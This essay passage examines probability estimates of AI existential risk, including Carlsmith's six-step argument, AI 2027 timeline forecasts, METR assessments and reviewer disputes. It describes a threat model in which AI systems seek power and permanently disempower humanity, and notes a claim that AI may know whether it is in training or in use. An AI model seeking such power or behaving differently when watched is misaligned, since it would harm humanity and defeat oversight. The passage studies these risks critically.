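In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He divided the scenario into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. These are the figures from the first version, in 2021.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outdoes the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
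| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive enough to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The invented race between two countries in the previous section changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of about 7 percent, so one author's revision within about a year would be enough to change which game the countries are playing.

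Multiplying probabilities magnifies small differences between them. Six steps at 80 percent each give 26 percent, and six at 90 percent give 53 percent. Two people who differ by ten points on every step can therefore differ by a factor of two on the result, and there are no past AI takeovers to show whose estimate is closer.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst divides up the problem. Carlsmith warned that people hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the product of their probabilities. The same habit can raise the estimate of disaster when the steps are conditions for survival. If someone argues that humanity will survive only if six things go right, and gives each an 80 percent chance, survival has a probability of 26 percent and catastrophe 74 percent. AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps on Carlsmith's list happening, so he treated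 their product as a lower bound.

Kahn's team had studied the effects of war separately, and multiplied steps can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard, in which case all six steps are certain, or easier, in which case each has a 60 percent chance. If the two cases are equally likely, each step taken alone has a probability of 80 percent, and multiplying gives 26 percent. The true figure is

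(1 + 0.6⁶) / 2 ≈ 52 percent,

because each step that happens is a sign that control is hard. The second step should count as 85 percent once the first has happened, and the sixth as 97 percent. Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each figure assumes the earlier steps. But the person filling in the table has to imagine five disasters in a row and then judge the sixth as if they had really occurred, which is difficult to do well.

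Better measurement helps with only some of the steps. If the first two steps come true, the remaining four figures multiply to about 10 percent, so the estimate doubles without anyone learning anything new about how AI would behave. Researchers can also study some of what the middle steps depend on. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) set Carlsmith's premises beside related claims, including the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Experimenters can test that claim on existing models, but they cannot test whether a system would succeed in permanently disempowering humanity.

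### Whether to state a number at all

Carlsmith published the figures anyway because he thought they conveyed a best guess and allowed productive disagreement better than a phrase such as "significant risk" would. Kahn had defended his explicit guesses in much the same way.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers for their own probabilities, and the answers differed enormously. Nate Soares of MIRI gave more than 75 percent, while the philosopher David Thorstad gave less than one in a million. Both could have agreed that the risk deserved study, so the numbers revealed a difference that words might have hidden. But the numbers couldn't show who was right, and combining them doesn't help, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 75 percent and one in a million is about 38 percent, and the geometric average is about 0.09 percent.

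Thorstad objected that Carlsmith had argued too little for the central claim, that AI with the wrong goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity. If Thorstad is right, a probability of 40 or 65 percent for a step in the argument mostly reflects how plausible Carlsmith finds that step. Other people can still use such a figure to see where they disagree with Carlsmith, but they should not treat it as evidence as they would a measured failure rate. A government that wanted to use it to justify an expensive policy would first need an argument for each step.

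Agreement between several estimates can also be misleading when one person has supplied all the inputs. In August 2026 the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made three forecasts of when coding would be automated, one based on the length of tasks AI could complete, one on company revenue, and one on how much AI sped up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the uncertain inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledged in a note that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

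Kokotajlo had a wide range of figures to choose from for how much AI currently speeds up programmers. Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 4 times on average in an April survey. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on 2. The simple version of the model assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every 5 months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Reaching full automation takes 21 months from a starting speed-up of 2, 13 months from 4, and 44 months from 1.04.

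### Reviewers, charts and redactions

Green worried that scientific language would stop citizens from arguing back. *AI 2027* came with five research appendices and a claim that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. titotal observed that some reviewers had seen only parts of it, and that casual readers who saw the charts might take the forecast for a rigorous extrapolation. The most widely shared chart did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling became 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent.

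Green's charge is fair for readers who saw only the charts, but outsiders could and did argue back in detail. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* even concluded that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

Evidence held by companies is harder for the public to check. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. The report lists the important evidence that METR could not discuss and adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues then named the report as the biggest reason for their new forecast. Anyone who wants to dispute the 2027 date is therefore in much the same position as a citizen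 in 1959 who wanted to dispute the danger to American bombers.

Independent reviewers make this problem less serious than it was at RAND. In May, METR (2026) rejected part of Anthropic's case about risk, finding that a staff survey in an earlier report provided little evidence about the overall danger. Its reasons included the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

Brodie had warned that McNamara's advisers carried their authority on weapons costs into questions of war and peace. Lifland and colleagues made a similar move in the November forecast, going from a calculation about speed to the claims that AI companies were not on track to make such systems safe and that an industry-wide pause was urgent. They may be right, but skill at extrapolating benchmarks is no guide to either claim. The first needs evidence about safety methods, and the case for a pause also depends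 on what governments and rival companies would do.

### Governments in the forecast

*AI 2027* included political predictions. In its account of mid-2026, the Chinese government recognizes the importance of AI, consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. By August 2026 the authors thought that this had not happened. They judged overall progress to be running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them, but their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public mind. Brodie would not have been surprised by these errors, although there were only a handful of predictions and the authors suspected that they had chosen a poor survey for measuring public attention.

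Since August the team has forecast only what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer than mixing politics and technology in one number, but the condition is easy to lose. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 40 percent chance that governments or companies slow things down enough to prevent it. The chance that it really happens by then is

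0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent.

A minister who remembers only the first figure will think the event more likely than not. In 2025, FutureSearch had tried to include politics in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. Its forecasters moved their date for superhuman coding back by about a year, partly because governments might intervene or China might invade Taiwan. They had to judge those possibilities without a model, as a historian or diplomat would.

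A conditional forecast is also harder to score. If governments agreed to the pause that Lifland and colleagues want, nobody would find out whether AI could have replaced human researchers in 2027.
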